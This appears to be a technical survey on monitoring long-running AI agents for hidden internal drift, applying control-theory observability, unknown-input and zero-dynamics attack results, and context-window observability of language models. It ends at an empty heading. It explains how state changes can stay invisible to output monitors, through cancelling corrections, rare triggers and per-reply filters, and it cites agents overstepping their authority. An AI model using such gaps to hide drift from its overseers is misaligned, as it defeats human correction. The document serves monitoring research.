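# Detecting unobserved internal drift in long-running AI agents from their outputs alone

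## What can drift inside a long-running agent, and what a monitor sees

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop so that the model can act as well as answer. The harness gives the model a text, and the model generates a continuation. If the continuation requests a tool (a shell command, a web search, an edit to a file), the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model generates again. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as the basic unit of agent work, which an agent may repeat over many turns and sessions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails as parts of the harness.

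A long-running agent carries state from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "always-on" for any agent whose behaviour depends on state accumulated before the current task. An agent that runs once a day is always-on if it uses notes from the day before, but one that runs continuously and resets between requests is not. The state an agent carries can change, and the change may not show in its replies or actions for a long time. How much can an observer learn about such a change from the replies and actions alone?

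*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes one such agent in unusual detail. The agent assisted a physician-scientist from 31 January to 2 December 2026. Between May and December, its memory directory grew from 502 files to 1,627, its reusable procedures shrank from 57 files to 50, and the service route that carried most of its model calls changed. Any of these changes could have altered how the agent handled a manuscript, but Alzahrani's records contain no independent assessment of whether they did.

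Persistent state of this kind is now common. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists seven commercial assistants with long-term memory, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and all but Mistral's have it on by default. Zarzycki's *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found standing instructions for agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. However, *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) identifies five coding agents that keep no memory between sessions, four of them built only for benchmarks. Research has mostly focused on helping agents accumulate state. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, while 88 deal with auditing its use and 27 with any form of rollback.

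### The carriers of state

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a compact model of how carried state turns into action. In slightly altered notation, the agent's action at step $t$ is a random draw

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_t, c_t, h_t), \qquad c_t = R(o_t, M).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $p_t$ for the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the context) and $h_t$ for the recent history. $M$ is the memory store, and $R$ is the retrieval step that selects the part $c_t$ relevant to the current observation $o_t$. After acting, the agent may write to $M$. Apart from the weights, everything that affects what the model generates passes through the context. An entry in $M$ that retrieval does not return therefore has no effect on the action $a_t$. Its content could change completely without changing the distribution of actions, which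 accounts for much of the monitor's difficulty.

Real agents have more carriers than the formula does.

| Carrier | Who writes it | How long it lasts | How it reaches the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | User, harness, tools and model | Until the session ends or the harness trims or summarises it | The model reads it at every step |
| Stored memory | The model, through a tool, or a background process | Until something overwrites or deletes it | Through a search, or when the model opens the file |
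| Instruction files | Developers, and increasingly agents | Until someone edits them | The harness loads them at the start, or when the agent enters their folder |
| Skills (reusable procedures) | Developers, or the agent after a success | Until someone revises or removes them | The harness lists their names, and the model fetches the full text on demand |
| Working files | The agent, its tools, other people | As long as the project keeps them | Only when the agent reads them |
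| Permissions, schedules, open tasks | Operators, users, the agent | Until they expire or someone revokes them | They allow or block a tool call, or start a run |
| Weights | Training by the developer; in some systems, updates during use | Until the next update or change of model | They shape every token |

The context is the shortest-lived of these. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates it from the session, an append-only log of everything that happened. The log can be complete even when the context has lost material, such as a standing rule, because compaction replaces older messages with a summary and trimming removes old tool results. Anthropic describes both as irreversible decisions about what to keep, made before anyone knows which details a later turn will need.

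Stored memory lasts longer, and the agent often writes it. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. *Agent Memory* (2026) contrasts older retrieval systems, which searched a fixed collection of documents, with current agents, which build the collection from their own interactions and may summarise, merge or rewrite it in later sessions. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the content of memory, in its structure (how entries link to one another) and in its policy (the rules by which the agent adds, updates and deletes entries). Some systems learn that policy by reinforcement learning. A changed policy is easy to miss because every stored entry may still be correct when someone checks.

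A monitor can hardly treat an agent's instruction files as constant. In Zarzycki's census, developers or agents edited 81.8% of the instruction sets after creation, and 41.7% of the sets have at least one commit that carries a coding agent's mark. These marked commits cast doubt on the reason *Inside the Scaffold* gives for excluding instruction files from persistent memory, which is that the agent never writes them. However, the marks are incomplete and do not establish which sentences an agent wrote.

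The route by which a file reaches the context matters as much as the text. Zhang and colleagues gave agents nine tasks, each of which turned on one written rule, and delivered the same rule file in eight ways, with four runs each. When they renamed the file from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md, the coding agent Claude Code did not load it, and obedience to three of the rules fell from four runs in four to none. An audit of the file's text would have found nothing wrong. (Zarzycki dates Claude Code's support for the second filename to September 2026, so an update to the harness may since have restored those rules without anyone touching them.)

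Weights are the carrier that outsiders find hardest to inspect, and in most current agents they stay fixed during use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of learning on the job, covers both possibilities in one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n),$$

where $s_n$ is the state that the harness keeps, $e_n$ the agent's new experience and $U_n$ the update. All 17 combinations of harness and model in the benchmark's tests kept $\theta$ frozen and learned through $s$ alone. Ding and colleagues do describe systems that fold recent experience into small sets of additional weights while the agent works. Nobody can open such an update and read it as one reads a memory file, nor delete a single fact from it. And an agent whose weights never learn anything can still acquire new ones overnight, when its operator or provider switches models.

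### Why no carrier holds the goal

None of these carriers has a dedicated place for the agent's goal. A system prompt may state a task, and a task list may hold open items, but the goal that matters to a monitor is which actions the agent tends to choose across the situations it could meet. That depends on how the weights respond to everything in the context, including the written goal. The tests by Zhang and colleagues give a small example. OpenAI's Codex obeyed eight of the nine rules in every run, but neither it nor any other agent tested ever obeyed the remaining one, which the file ranked highest in priority. Anyone who inferred the agent's priorities from the file would have been wrong about that rule.

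*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as a shift in the agent's governing objective without authorisation from an authenticated source, and distinguishes it from ordinary refinement. An agent that is fixing an authentication bug and also updates a related security library is still on its task, but if it turns to speeding up unrelated database queries, it has drifted. That drift is immediately visible in the agent's actions. Drift is harder for a monitor to detect when the old and new objectives call for the same actions in the situations the agent meets. The agent's behaviour can reveal the drift only under a trigger condition, a situation in which the original and drifted agents would act differently.

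### Drift and the baseline

Internal drift is a lasting change in an agent's internal state away from an approved baseline, whether or not its outputs change. A misleading tool result that disappears when the session ends doesn't count as drift, unless the agent saved it first.

The 2026 literature also uses "drift" for several other things. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reserves "state drift" for an agent that acts on an outdated version of a fact although the current version is in its context. The agent fails to use the state, but the stored facts need not have changed. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses "agentic authority drift" for a change in what a deployed agent is able or permitted to do. This counts as internal drift in one carrier when it departs from what someone approved. Lam and colleagues use two terms that also count as internal drift: semantic drift, where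 repeated summarising distorts a stored fact, and procedural drift, where the agent reinforces a poor way of working.

Falling performance is different from internal drift, because the world can change while the agent stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested coding agents on tasks that depend on a particular version of a software library. For the library Torch, the agents passed 75.6% of tasks with documents for the right version, 37.8% with documents only for other versions, and 71.1% with no documents. If an agent has the correct documents in memory and its project then upgrades the library, its success rate may halve although its internal state hasn't changed. Conversely, a corrupted skill can go unused for months while every score holds steady.

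An odd action can also be due to chance, because the model samples its output and the same state can produce different actions on different runs. A single odd action therefore proves little, but repeated runs can help rule out chance. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents overstepped their authority in multi-step tool use and found a standard deviation below 0.02 across four runs for every model. Tasks that went wrong at least once did so in roughly 83–86% of runs. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for these failures. But the result is not evidence that the agents' state changed, since a disposition they had from the start would recur just as reliably.

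A monitor compares the agent with a baseline, which can describe either the agent's state or its behaviour. *AgentRiskBOM* uses a baseline of state, a versioned record of what the agent may do, whose versions reviewers can compare before each deployment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes a baseline of behaviour. Testers run the system repeatedly on one task with the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory held fixed, and the spread of results gives a "variance envelope" within which variation counts as normal. This method requires control over the initial memory, which an outside observer of a deployed agent does not have.

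An agent that is supposed to learn needs a baseline that changes. In *Continual Learning Exam*, each of the 120 tasks is a sequence of five work assignments, and the later ones build on knowledge from the earlier ones. An agent frozen in its first-day state would show no drift, but it would fail at what the benchmark measures. The sensible baseline for such an agent is the state that approved updates would have produced by now, and drift is the distance between that state and the actual one. Maintaining this baseline takes work, because somebody has to decide which updates to approve. An easier approach, which the military testing paper mentions as promising, is to compare recent behaviour with an adaptive baseline. If that baseline adapts to whatever the agent has lately been doing, it will also adapt to a slow enough drift, which will then never set off an alarm.

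### What the monitor can read

Monitors differ in how much of an agent they can see. The outermost layer is the final text the agent delivers, followed by its tool calls, which are the actions it requests and their arguments. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, though providers may withhold or condense it. Token probabilities are the odds the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and the final text shows only one draw from them. The next layers are the agent's memory and files, then its activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes an input), and finally its weights. A company that rents a model and runs its own harness can usually read everything except the activations and weights, which only the developer can see unless it has published the model.

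"Outputs alone" means final text and tool calls. Written reasoning is optional, since not every monitor gets it. The monitored output is whatever part of this material the monitor records. A log that keeps only the names of tool calls records much less than one that also keeps their arguments.

Output and state overlap more than this ordering suggests. When an agent saves a note through a memory tool, it makes a tool call, so a monitor that logs full arguments records the note. Given the memory's initial contents and a complete log, the monitor could even reconstruct the memory. The reconstruction fails once something else writes to memory, such as a background process that merges entries, a colleague who edits a file, or a harness that generates its own summary.

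Access to memory does not always reveal more than careful reading of outputs, because the memory a vendor displays is itself an output and can be incomplete. Jarin and colleagues invented users with 83 personal attributes, revealed these in conversation to five commercial assistants, and compared each assistant's visible memory page with its answers to questions about each attribute. ChatGPT's page showed 39.8% of the attributes, and its answers revealed another 31.3 percentage points. Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none. Claude had no gap between its page and its answers, and the average gap across the five assistants was 21.2 points. The researchers deliberately chose uncommon values for the attributes, so general knowledge is unlikely to explain the correct answers.

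"Observability" has two meanings that are easy to confuse here. In control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term around 1960, a system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs, and there is a formal test for this. In software engineering, observability means the practice of logging and tracing what a program does. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses the software engineering sense when it lists observability among the dimensions of harness design, alongside sandboxing and human approval.

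A team can record a lot of a system's output and still be unable to infer its internal state. In an early version of Anthropic's agent service, engineers could see a running session only through a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same. In control-theory terms, these states were indistinguishable, and storing more of the same stream would not have separated them. An engineer could find the cause by opening a shell inside the container, which is direct instrumentation. But the container often also held users' data, and Anthropic writes that in practice this left its engineers unable to debug.

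## When outputs determine internal state: the mathematics of observability

Control theory's formal test for observability applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and separate effects add up. A language-model agent is not linear, but the linear case is still useful because it is completely solved and includes several ways for internal state to change without the change showing in the outputs. If this can happen in a system of two or three numbers, we cannot assume that it won't happen in an agent with a thousand files. However, a guarantee proved for linear systems may fail for an agent.

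### Kalman's rank test

The standard linear model in discrete time is

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the internal state at step $t$, written as a list of $n$ numbers, $u(t)$ is the inputs, and $y(t)$ is the monitored outputs. The matrix $A$ describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, $B$ describes how inputs change it, and $C$ describes which parts of it reach the output. The theory makes the monitor's task easier by assuming that the monitor knows all three matrices exactly, which nobody does for an agent.

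The monitor wants to find the starting state $x(0)$. Since effects add up, it can calculate what the known inputs contributed to each output and subtract that. What remains is $Cx(0)$ at the first step, $CAx(0)$ at the second, $CA^2x(0)$ at the third, and so on. Each is a linear equation in the unknown $x(0)$, and stacking the first $n$ of them gives the observability matrix

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}.$$

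The system is observable if and only if this matrix has rank $n$, a criterion that goes back to Kálmán and that *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) states in this form. Rank $n$ means there are $n$ independent equations for $n$ unknowns. Without noise, observing the outputs for more than $n$ steps adds nothing, because $A^n$ is a combination of lower powers of $A$ and later outputs therefore only combine earlier equations. The matrix $B$ does not appear in the test, so in a linear system the choice of inputs does not affect whether the monitor can find the state.

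If the rank is below $n$, there are nonzero changes $v$ with $\mathcal{O}v = 0$, and adding one to the state alters no current or later output. Together with zero, these changes form the unobservable subspace, which *Informativity of noisy data for structural properties of linear systems* (2020) describes as the largest subspace that $C$ sends to zero and that $A$ maps into itself. The condition on $A$ excludes changes that leave the current output the same but alter a later one.

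### Two records behind one plan

Take an agent's state to be three numbers: a plan, which the monitor sees, and two stored records, which it doesn't. At each step the plan keeps half its old value and adds 0.2 times the first record and 0.3 times the second. The records keep their values. So

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.25 & 0.3 & 0.45 \end{bmatrix}.$$

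In the last two rows of $\mathcal{O}$, the entries for the records are $(0.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.45)$, and the second pair is 1.5 times the first. The rank is therefore 2, but the test requires 3.

The missing direction is $(0, 3, -2)$, which raises the first record by 3 and lowers the second by 2. Suppose both records start at 5. They add $0.2 \cdot 5 + 0.3 \cdot 5 = 2.5$ to the plan at every step. If something changes them to 8 and 3, they still add $0.2 \cdot 8 + 0.3 \cdot 3 = 2.5$, so the plan follows the same course indefinitely, although both records are now wrong. Two successive outputs determine the combination $0.2x_2 + 0.3x_3$, which is functionally observable even though neither record is observable on its own.

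This result does not depend on the chosen numbers. An equivalent test, named after Popov, Belevitch and Hautus, uses eigenvectors, the directions that $A$ only stretches or shrinks. In the form that *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) uses, a system is observable if and only if no eigenvector $v$ of $A$ has $Cv = 0$. Suppose the state contains $k$ records that keep their values. Subtracting the identity matrix from $A$ turns the rows for those records into zeros, so $A$ has at least $k$ independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. Any nonzero combination of them is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. With fewer than $k$ outputs, some such combination contributes zero to every output, so the outputs cannot reveal it. In *Minimal Inputs/Outputs for a Networked System*, Zhou (2016) proved that the fewest outputs that can make a linear system observable equals the largest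 number of independent eigenvectors sharing one eigenvalue.

By December the memory directory of Alzahrani's research agent held 1,627 files. If each were a single number that kept its value, a fixed linear system would need at least 1,627 independent outputs to reveal them all. Permanent storage therefore makes it hard for an observer to work out the state by waiting for more outputs. The figure is not an estimate for the real agent, because each of its replies carries far more than one number and its files matter at different times.

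The plan alone cannot reveal both records because they have the same eigenvalue. If the first record lost a tenth of its value at each step while the second kept all of it, their contributions to the plan would change at different speeds, so the rank would be 3 and the plan would reveal both. Zhao, Duncan and Howey (2015), in *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries*, found the same problem in a common battery model with two hidden voltages that decay over time. The terminal voltage depends on their sum, so if both decay at the same rate, no measurement at the terminals can separate them. In practice the two rates differ widely, so battery engineers avoid the problem. But designers of agent memory usually want every entry to last, which gives all entries the same rate.

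### Changes that fade and changes that barely show

Some unobservable changes fade on their own, and a system is called detectable if all of them do. In the eigenvector test, this means that any eigenvector with $Cv = 0$ must have an eigenvalue of magnitude less than 1. The two-record system is not detectable, because its hidden direction has eigenvalue 1. If both records instead lost a tenth of their value at each step, the rank would still be 2 and the change would still be invisible, but only about 0.5% of it would remain after 50 steps.

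A monitor needs detectability to keep a running estimate of the state. The usual tool is the Kalman estimator, which predicts the next output and uses the prediction error to correct its estimate. According to *On the genericity properties in networked estimation* (2012), the error of this estimator is stable if and only if the outputs reveal all the unstable modes, the parts of the state that grow if left alone. In an agent, a difference in state that is confined to the context resembles a mode that fades, but one saved to memory can be expected to persist.

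The rank test gives a yes or a no, and a yes can be worth little. As *Partitioning and Observability in Linear Systems via Submodular Optimization* (2025) notes, the rank is a qualitative measure, and the quantitative ones come from the observability Gramian. Over $T$ steps this is the matrix

$$W_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} (A^\top)^\tau C^\top C A^\tau,$$

and $v^\top W_T v$ is the total squared change in the outputs that a change $v$ in the starting state produces. The smallest eigenvalue of $W_T$ belongs to the change of unit size that shows least. If it is zero over at least $n$ steps, the system is unobservable, and if it is tiny, the system is observable on paper only.

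Suppose, for example, that at each step a plan keeps half its value and adds 0.01 times a permanent record. The observability matrix has full rank, so two noiseless readings of the plan would reveal the record exactly. Raising the record by 1 shifts the plan by an amount that climbs towards 0.02. Now suppose the starting plan is known and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 50 readings, the best possible test separates the old and new values of the record by only 1.4 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 500 readings the separation is 4.5 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

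The internal state of a larger system tends to be harder to infer from its outputs. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) proves that, for stable networks with symmetric connections, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian falls exponentially as the number of nodes per sensor rises. Nobody has shown that an agent's memory behaves like such a network, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few outputs will give a usable estimate of a large state, even an approximate one.

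### Drift as an unknown input

So far the state has changed only through $A$ and through inputs that the monitor knows. To include changes that come from elsewhere, such as unlogged edits to an agent's memory, add an unknown input $d(t)$, which the monitor neither sees nor has a model of:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Fd(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + Gd(t).$$

The matrices $F$ and $G$ describe where the unknown input enters the state and the output. This input makes the monitor's problem harder, since each step brings a new unknown. The question is whether the state can drift while the outputs stay exactly as they would have been without the input. Because the system is linear, we can subtract the undisturbed run from the disturbed one, which reduces the question to whether the state can be nonzero while the output is zero at every step. Motions of this kind are the system's zero dynamics.

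Observability and detectability have stronger versions that must hold whatever the unknown input does. A system is strongly observable if zero output forces the state to be zero, and strongly detectable if zero output forces the state to shrink towards zero. Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, defines both for any chosen function of the state and derives a rank condition for strong functional observability. With no unknown input and the whole state as the chosen function, this reduces to Kálmán's condition. In one of Darouach's examples, a system has three state variables and two outputs. Both outputs stay at zero while all three variables and the unknown input are nonzero, and the hidden state decays.

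There is a direct way to find the zero dynamics. Look for motions of the form $x(t) = z^t x_0$ and $d(t) = z^t g$, which multiply by the same number $z$ at each step. Substituting them into the model, with zero output, gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} zI - A & -F \\ C & G \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x_0 \\ g \end{bmatrix} = 0.$$

The values of $z$ at which this matrix loses rank are the invariant zeros. In discrete time, a zero is stable if its magnitude is below 1. A system is strongly observable if and only if it has no invariant zeros, and strongly detectable if and only if all its invariant zeros are stable. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (Shaaban, Fourati and colleagues, 2024) applies this theorem to cars.

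The car is a physical example of zero dynamics. Shaaban and colleagues suppose that an attacker can add a turning force and that the monitor measures only how fast the car rotates. The attacker can choose the force so that the car slides sideways without rotating, and the measurement stays at zero. The sideways motion dies away by itself, so this system is strongly detectable though not strongly observable. If the monitor measures sideways acceleration instead, the system has a different zero, which is unstable for some combinations of tyre stiffness and axle position, so the car's motion can grow without limit while the measurement stays at zero.

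Strong detectability constrains the hidden quantity only when the output is exactly zero, which is a problem for real monitors because they accept outputs that are nearly normal. *On the existence of strong functional observer* (Di Loreto and Ébérard, 2025) gives a system in which an output of exactly zero forces the hidden quantity to vanish, but an output that only shrinks towards zero does not. In this example, the output oscillates faster and faster as it shrinks, and the hidden quantity never settles. An ordinary estimator that converges for every unknown input exists only under the stricter condition that any output tending to zero forces the hidden quantity to zero.

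### A hidden offset that grows

A system can pass Kálmán's test and still fail badly once drift enters. Take a plan $x_1$, a stored record $x_2$ and an unknown input $d$:

$$x_1(t+1) = 0.5x_1(t) + x_2(t) + d(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = x_2(t) - 0.1d(t), \qquad y(t) = x_1(t).$$

Both numbers are deviations from the correct value, so zero means no error. Without $d$, the system is observable because its observability matrix, with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, has rank 2. If the record were off by 0.01, the plan would be off by 0.01 one step later, and its error would settle at 0.02.

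Now let $d(t) = -x_2(t)$ and start with the plan at 0 and the record at 0.01. The unknown input cancels the record's effect on the plan, so the plan stays at 0. The record, however, becomes $x_2 + 0.1x_2 = 1.1x_2$ at each step. After 50 steps it is $0.01 \cdot 1.1^{50}$, or about 1.17, while the monitor has received only zeros.

One can read $d$ as a correction to the visible output that also writes to memory. For example, a coding agent might have a stored note that recommends a slightly wrong method. A checking step repairs the draft before anyone sees it, and the agent then records that the job went well, which strengthens the note. The checker does not need to know what is in memory, because the draft is off by exactly $x_2$ and removing that error produces the right $d$. No attacker is involved. This is an illustration with coefficients chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not a measurement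 of any agent.

Whether a system is strongly detectable depends on how the correction affects memory. The output stays at zero in every row of the following table, but only the last system is strongly detectable.

| Effect of each correction on the record | Invariant zero | Offset after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a tenth of the current offset | 1.1 | 1.17 |
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| Removes a tenth of the current offset | 0.9 | 0.00005 |

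The example requires the record to start with an offset. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) points out that an attack along the zero dynamics is perfectly hidden only if the state begins in the right place, and that a large mismatch can reveal it. A small mismatch may not reveal it. If the record above starts at 0 and an outside influence supplies the same sequence of values for $d$ as before, the plan is off by 0.01 after one step and always by less than 0.02. The record still reaches 1.16 after 50 steps, and any monitor that tolerates deviations of 0.02 would miss the drift.

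### Undetectable attacks and test signals

The most general statement about hidden changes of this kind comes from research on the security of power grids and water networks. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, model an attack as an unknown input and give the monitor full knowledge of the system. Write $y(x_0, d, t)$ for the output at time $t$ from starting state $x_0$ under attack $d$. The attack is undetectable if and only if there are starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ with

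$$y(x_1, d, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

An attack is undetectable if some normal condition of the system would have produced the same outputs. Such attacks exist exactly when the system has invariant zeros. One example destabilises a model of a power network with three generators, and another steals water from a reservoir in a model of a municipal supply.

They also compared monitors that check each measurement separately with monitors that use the relations between measurements over time. The first kind can't detect any attack that acts only on the state, however large. A filter that grades each of an agent's replies on its own has much the same weakness. It can catch an unacceptable reply, but not an acceptable one that is inconsistent with last week's.

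Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that injecting a test signal into a linear system and watching the response does not help detect an otherwise undetectable attack. The output is the sum of a part due to the attack and a part due to the test signal $w$, so adding $w$ changes the attacked and the normal output by the same amount. If the two outputs were equal before, they are equal afterwards, whether or not the attacker knows $w$. Test signals do expose cruder attacks, such as replaying old sensor readings. The same proof applies to random noise, which also makes other attacks harder to detect.

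The result assumes that the attack is added to a system that otherwise stays the same. If drift instead alters the matrix $A$ by $\Delta A$, its effect on the next state is $\Delta A\,x(t)$. This effect grows as $x(t)$ grows in a direction that $\Delta A$ acts on, and inputs can move $x(t)$ in that direction. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (Münster, Brøndt and colleagues, 2026) uses this to detect small changes in a system's parameters. Its method chooses the input sequence that maximizes the detectability of whichever candidate fault is hardest to detect. In simulations of a simple mechanical system, this outperformed passive monitoring.

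Defenders can also change the system deliberately. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) proposes varying its parameters at random, so that an attacker can't work out which changes will cancel. *Detectability of Intermittent Zero-Dynamics Attack in Networked Control Systems* (2019) discusses switching a network's connections for the same purpose, and warns that earlier versions of this defence assume the attacker ignores the switching.

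### Inputs that select what the agent reads

In the linear model, $C$ is fixed, so the same mixture of the state reaches the output whatever the input. In an agent, what the retrieval step returns depends on the input, so $C$ in effect varies with the input. This difference both helps and hurts the monitor.

The simplest model of this has $k$ permanent records and an input $u(t)$ that selects one of them, so the output is $y(t) = x_{u(t)}(t)$. If $C$ were fixed, Zhou's result would require $k$ outputs. Here a single output reveals all $k$ records after $k$ inputs that each select a different one. But the outputs contain no information about a record that no input selects, however long the agent runs. The rank of the stacked equations equals the number of different records that the inputs have selected.

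Observability in nonlinear systems generally depends on the inputs. *Nonlinear Unknown Input Observability and Unknown Input Reconstruction* (2022) lists this among the differences from the linear case. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference using pairs of states. If any input distinguishes two states of a linear system, every input does. Two states of a nonlinear system may give the same outputs for some inputs and different outputs for others, and finding an input that separates them can be difficult. Pasqualetti's result on test signals therefore does not apply to agents, and the monitor has a reason to choose inputs carefully.

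There is even a result that a single input can be enough. For systems whose equations are analytic (smooth enough to equal their own power series), Sussmann proved that "universal" inputs exist, which separate every pair of states that any input can separate. *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (2024) builds on this theorem and adds that universality is a generic property, so a typical input has it. It would be a mistake to expect the same of agents. Their inputs are discrete text, their tools and file lookups switch abruptly, and a memory entry may come up only when a request contains a particular name. A month of ordinary requests can easily fail to include it. (Theorems about what a language model's text reveals of the computation behind it are a separate matter, and they do not cover files that the model never reads.)

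The monitor may also fail to see which part of the state the agent used. *S-Bus* (2026) studied language-model agents that work on shared data and fetch it over a network. In one coding workload, 73.9% of the agents' reads of shared state could not be seen from network requests, and the share ranged from 51.1% to 83.6% across subject areas. An agent might fetch some data at step 5 and use it again at step 12 from its conversation history, with no new request. These figures don't measure how many reads changed what an agent did, but a monitor with a log of requests still cannot assume it knows which records its inputs have tested.

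### Can drift that never shows matter?

The statement that a change in an agent's memory "never shows" may describe at least three different situations. A sceptic could object that such a change is not worth detecting, because people use an agent for what it does, and a change that never affects what it does causes no harm. This objection has some force, but it holds in only one of these situations.

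In the first case, two internal states produce the same sequence of outputs for every sequence of inputs. The theory of finite-state machines calls such states equivalent (*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, 2013). The sceptic is right that the difference between equivalent states has no effect on the monitored outputs, and no probe will find it. But states are equivalent only relative to the system that reads them. In the two-record example, the plan gave the records weights of 0.2 and 0.3, so a change of $+3$ and $-2$ cancelled. Suppose the operator switches to a new model that weights them 0.3 and 0.2. The same change now moves the plan by 0.5 at the next step and by 1 in the long run. Stored memory can outlast the model that wrote it, so a difference that had no effect under the old model can change the outputs after an upgrade.

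Unknown inputs make this situation more common. *Nonlinear Unknown Input Observability* (2017) extends the definition to cover them. Roughly, two states are indistinguishable if, whatever the monitor's inputs, unknown inputs could have made their outputs match. The growing offset is hidden in this sense while the corrections continue. If the checking step fails after 50 steps, the plan jumps from 0 to 1.17. To the monitor, this would look like a sudden fault with a recent cause, although the offset behind it had been growing since the first day.

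The second situation is that the two states differ, but only on inputs that have not yet occurred. The objection fails here because matching outputs so far do not guarantee matching outputs later. An agent's notes may contain a wrong rule for refunds above a certain amount, and every refund so far may have been smaller. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a subtler hypothetical case, in which an agent steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons shift to ones that a dishonest applicant could exploit. A test on the distribution of outputs would detect no change. More data of the same kind does not help much. If a trigger condition occurs independently in one task out of a thousand, the chance that 500 tasks contain none is about 61%, and if it never occurs in the present workload, waiting will not help. New kinds of input could reveal the drift immediately.

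In the third situation, the two states already produce different outputs, but the difference is too small to detect in the available data, as with the record that shifted the plan by 0.02 under noise of 0.1. Münster and colleagues make the same point about machines, where uncertainty in the model and variability in the data can obscure a small fault over a finite period of observation. More data does help here, as do inputs that enlarge the effect. Weak drift can still do harm, because an effect too small to notice in 50 tasks may add up over the many thousands that a widely used agent carries out.

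Each of these situations produces a string of acceptable outputs, so the monitor cannot determine which one it is in from such a log alone.

The objection also assumes that the monitored outputs include everything the agent does, but they usually include only part of it. In the stolen-water example, the sensor readings stay normal while the reservoir empties, though anyone who looked at the reservoir would see the loss. Similarly, a monitor that logs only the names of an agent's tool calls will record the same entry whether the agent emails a report to its user or to a stranger. Two states that are equivalent for that monitor can therefore have very different consequences for people. Monitoring additional outputs can fix this, as *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) says of machines whose existing sensors don't reveal their internal temperature, but someone first has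 to know which output is missing.

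## What text output reveals about a language model's internal state

Part of a language model's internal state is easy to follow from outside, because every word the model generates goes into its context and influences the next one. In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) found that this makes a language model observable in the control-theory sense if its whole context is visible text, but that the guarantee fails once something hidden enters the context.

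### The token window as a state

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take in at most $c$ of them at a time. Liu and colleagues treat this window of $c$ tokens as the state $x(t)$. At each step a function $\phi$, which the weights determine, turns the window into a list of scores $y(t)$, one for each possible next token. A selection rule $\pi$ then picks a token $u(t)$:

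$$y(t) = \phi(x(t)), \qquad u(t) = \pi(y(t)), \qquad x(t+1) = (x_2(t), \dots, x_c(t), u(t)).$$

The new token joins the end of the window and the oldest one drops out.

Suppose the window holds four tokens, all unknown to the monitor. Once the model has written "open the", the monitor can identify the last two. Once the model has written "open the log file", the monitor can identify all four, because the unknown tokens have dropped out. The theorem shows that, in general, the monitor can identify the last $t$ tokens after $t$ steps and the entire state after $c$ steps. The proof works for any $\phi$, so the monitor needs no information about the weights, whereas Kálmán's rank test requires an exact model of the system.

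This guarantee covers the current context window but not the starting one. By the time the monitor knows the whole current window, the starting one has disappeared, although it may have influenced every token since. Control theorists call a system reconstructible if its current state can be worked out from its outputs, and observable only if its starting state can be too. Liu and colleagues get full observability only by counting the whole context as part of the output, which in practice means the monitor has a record of the prompt.

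The theorem also doesn't cover the weights. Two models with different weights may write the same text for a month and then diverge. During that month their windows are identical, and a monitor can reconstruct both perfectly. But a copy of the window doesn't show how $\phi$ responds to it, and the agent's goals depend on that response.

### Hidden prompts and memories

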